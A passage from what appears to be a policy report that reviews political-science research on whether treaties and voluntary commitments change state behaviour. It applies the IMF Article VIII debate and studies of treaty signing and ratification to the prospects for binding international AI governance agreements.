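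Benveniste and colleagues found such goals in 80 treaties, which they grouped into eight areas of cooperation. The goals may have changed what governments did in only two areas, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer. Even there, the goals mainly encouraged states that already wanted to act and had little apparent effect on reluctant ones. The researchers treat two out of eight as an upper limit, because something else may have caused the change in both areas.

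The study is about goals inside treaties and whether policy changed, so it does not measure how often a separate voluntary text becomes law. It is still discouraging for the AI principles, because the environmental goals were at least precise enough for outsiders to measure progress, while most of the OECD's advice to governments is not.

In three of the five cases here (chemicals, bribery and tax), voluntary commitments became binding. Those three are well known partly for that reason, so the five cases are not a reliable guide to how often voluntary commitments become binding.

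### Do binding commitments change behaviour?

Countries that join a treaty, like those that adopt a voluntary text, might have behaved the same way anyway. Political scientists have tested this closely for Article VIII of the treaty that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions. For example, it must let a local importer obtain the foreign currency to pay a foreign supplier.

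IMF members may accept Article VIII at any time, but they cannot later withdraw their acceptance. Until they accept, they can keep their restrictions under transitional rules that have no time limit. Acceptance therefore moves a member from a looser commitment to a binding one within the same organisation, and many governments were slow to accept. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a new member had about a 25% chance of accepting within five years and a 50% chance within 31 years. Countries were more likely to accept if others in their region had done so.

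Simmons then compared 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, allowing for economic conditions such as growth, the balance of payments and swings in export and import prices. A typical country that had not accepted the article had an 87% chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69% for a similar country that had accepted it. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last used restrictions, and it had almost disappeared after six. Simmons concluded that governments kept their word in order to protect their reputation with investors and traders.

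*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) objected that the IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed, and in those years they already behaved much like signatories. The treaty might therefore have screened out governments that were unlikely to comply, without doing much to constrain those that joined.

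Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. To allow for them, von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together. In simplified form, a country signs if *wγ* + *μ* > 0 and restricts payments if *xβ* + *ε* > 0. Here *w* and *x* are measured conditions, *γ* and *β* are their weights, and *μ* and *ε* represent unmeasured factors. If the unmeasured factors that make a government more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict payments, *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated. In an ordinary regression, the effect of those factors will then look like an effect of the treaty.

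Among signatories, von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53, which is fairly strong. After accounting for it, von Stein found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them and had almost no effect after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, but it may later be tempted to break its promise, and the risk to its reputation gives it a reason not to. They added that a treaty may also cause good behaviour before signing, as a government prepares to join.

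Simmons and Hopkins also criticized von Stein's statistics. Her model included a variable marking the years after a country had signed, which predicted signing perfectly and so made the estimates unreliable. When they reran the model, allowing for selection lowered the estimated effect by only about four points in each of the first two years. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country had last restricted payments.

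For their own estimate, they used matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. Each case covered the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 cases, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. The paired countries were alike in their past restrictions and in signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43.

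Matching can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured, so it did not fully answer von Stein. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the data with a model that allowed for unmeasured factors but made fewer assumptions about how they were distributed. They concluded that both sides were partly right, because signatories differed from other states, as von Stein had argued, but signing also changed what they did.

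| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Measured economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of about 27 |
| von Stein | Joint model of signing and restricting | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched pairs of countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Joint model with looser assumptions | About 6 points on average for signatories, lasting a decade |

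It seems most likely that accepting Article VIII had a modest effect and that much of the difference between signatories and other countries predated signing. The effect may also have depended on who was in power. T. Camber Warren and co-authors found that a shift to the left or right in a country's government changed how likely the country was to comply.

Joining the AI Principles probably has less effect than accepting Article VIII, which is legally binding and contains one clear rule, and investors can punish a country that breaks it. The IMF also checked whether a country was ready before urging it to sign, which the OECD does not do for the AI Principles. Observers could therefore treat acceptance of Article VIII as a sign of readiness, even if the treaty then changed little. Researchers debating the treaty's effect also had about 3,100 yearly observations of IMF members, far more than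 nine non-member Adherents can supply.

### Why diplomats sign and parliaments delay

Contact between officials can lead states to sign a treaty without becoming legally bound by it. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a UN treaty against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many were slow to ratify it. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, uses this example to introduce a study of 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005.

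One argument is that diplomats who help to write a treaty become attached to it. They see their own wording in the text and feel bound by the compromises they made with colleagues from other countries. In talks on a treaty about genetically modified organisms, for instance, Brazil's deputy negotiator was pleased that one article matched the delegation's instructions almost word for word. Such diplomats then advise their governments to sign. They have much less influence over ratification, which depends on parliaments, opposition parties and interest groups at home.

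To test this, Elsig and Milewicz used the size of a country's UN mission in New York as a rough measure of its participation in negotiations. Each extra diplomat made a country between 0.8% and 1.9% more likely to sign a given treaty, but had no clear effect on whether it ratified. Large missions mostly belong to powerful countries, so this measure alone would not be convincing. For 13 prominent treaties, they also knew how many delegates each country had sent to the talks, which was only weakly related to its power. Each extra delegate made signing between 1.5% and 5.3% more likely. The link with ratification disappeared once they allowed for other factors, such as a country's wealth and how democratic it was.

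These results fit much of what has happened to the AI Convention, which had 21 signatories but only two ratifications by early December 2026. They also limit what to expect from years of meetings in GPAI or the Friends Group. Officials who attend may well come to favour a treaty and persuade their ministers to sign it, but they do not control the parliamentary vote. Even getting a signature is uncertain, as Argentina and Peru have shown.

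Ratifying a treaty does not guarantee better behaviour. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) studied government repression between 1976 and 1999 and found that governments often ratified human rights treaties as "window dressing", with little connection between what they promised and what they did. In some cases, ratification may even have made repression worse.

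Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that as human rights gained legitimacy around the world, campaign groups could use that legitimacy to press governments, and this did improve governments' conduct. They call their result a "paradox of empty promises" because insincere governments helped to strengthen a standard that others could later hold them to.

AI principles could have a similar delayed effect, although they start from a weaker position. The human rights treaties prohibit specific acts such as torture, and victims and their families can describe what happened. People often cannot tell that an AI system has affected them, and the OECD's loose wording gives campaigners little to cite. The effect also depends on campaign groups being free to work, which they are not in Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

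### Four conditions that helped

The cases differ in four ways that might explain why some voluntary texts led to binding rules: whether governments faced a reward for joining or a penalty for staying out, whether outsiders reviewed what governments did, whether the rule was precise enough to check, and whether a powerful state wanted a binding agreement. The entries in the table are judgements.

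| | Reward or penalty | Outside review | Precise rule | Powerful state in favour of binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Weak: non-parties lost access to the procedure in 2006 | Weak | Yes | Partly: the EU, but the United States did not ratify |
| Foreign bribery | Moderate: a seat in the OECD's working group | Strong | Yes | Yes: the United States |
| Tax transparency | Strong: threat of blacklisting and sanctions | Strong | Yes | Yes: the largest G20 economies |
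| Forests | None | Weak | No | Yes in 1992, but others blocked a treaty |
| Guidelines for multinationals | None for companies | Weak: contact points can publish conclusions | Mostly no | No |
| OECD AI Principles | Weak: access to GPAI and a better record for OECD applicants | Weak: covers Adherents as a group | No | No |
| Friends Group | Weak: training and contacts | None for governments | No | No |
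| Seoul commitments | None | Weak: non-profits check but have no authority | Partly | For domestic law, the EU and two US states |

All three cases that led to a binding agreement had a precise rule and at least one powerful supporter, and two had strong outside review. Only the tax havens faced a severe penalty, and they also had the least reason of their own to want the rules. This suggests that penalties matter most for unwilling governments, while willing ones mainly need assurance that their competitors will follow the same rules. Five cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed.

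Support from powerful countries does not guarantee a binding treaty, as the forest case shows. Wealthy countries wanted a forest treaty in 1992, but the forests they most wanted to protect were in countries that objected. The wealthy countries neither paid them enough to agree nor threatened them with anything serious. An AI treaty could face the same difficulty because the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, and a treaty without those two governments would leave out most of the important developers.

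The OECD Principles and the Friends Group meet none of the four conditions fully. The Seoul commitments come closer because they include a checkable task with a deadline, and their content most resembles later laws. This matches the pattern in the other fields. A legislature can make a promise to publish a safety framework binding by adding a fine, as California did, but it would have to rewrite most of the OECD's advice before anyone could enforce it.

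The cases also suggest that governments that already restrict their own companies might push for a binding AI agreement. The United States sought a treaty on bribery after it had restricted its own companies, and the European Community had restricted its chemical exporters before the Rotterdam talks. The EU is now in a similar position because its AI Act places duties on developers that their competitors in many other markets do not have. But the AI Convention does little to reduce that difference, since it lets other countries rely on voluntary measures for private companies.
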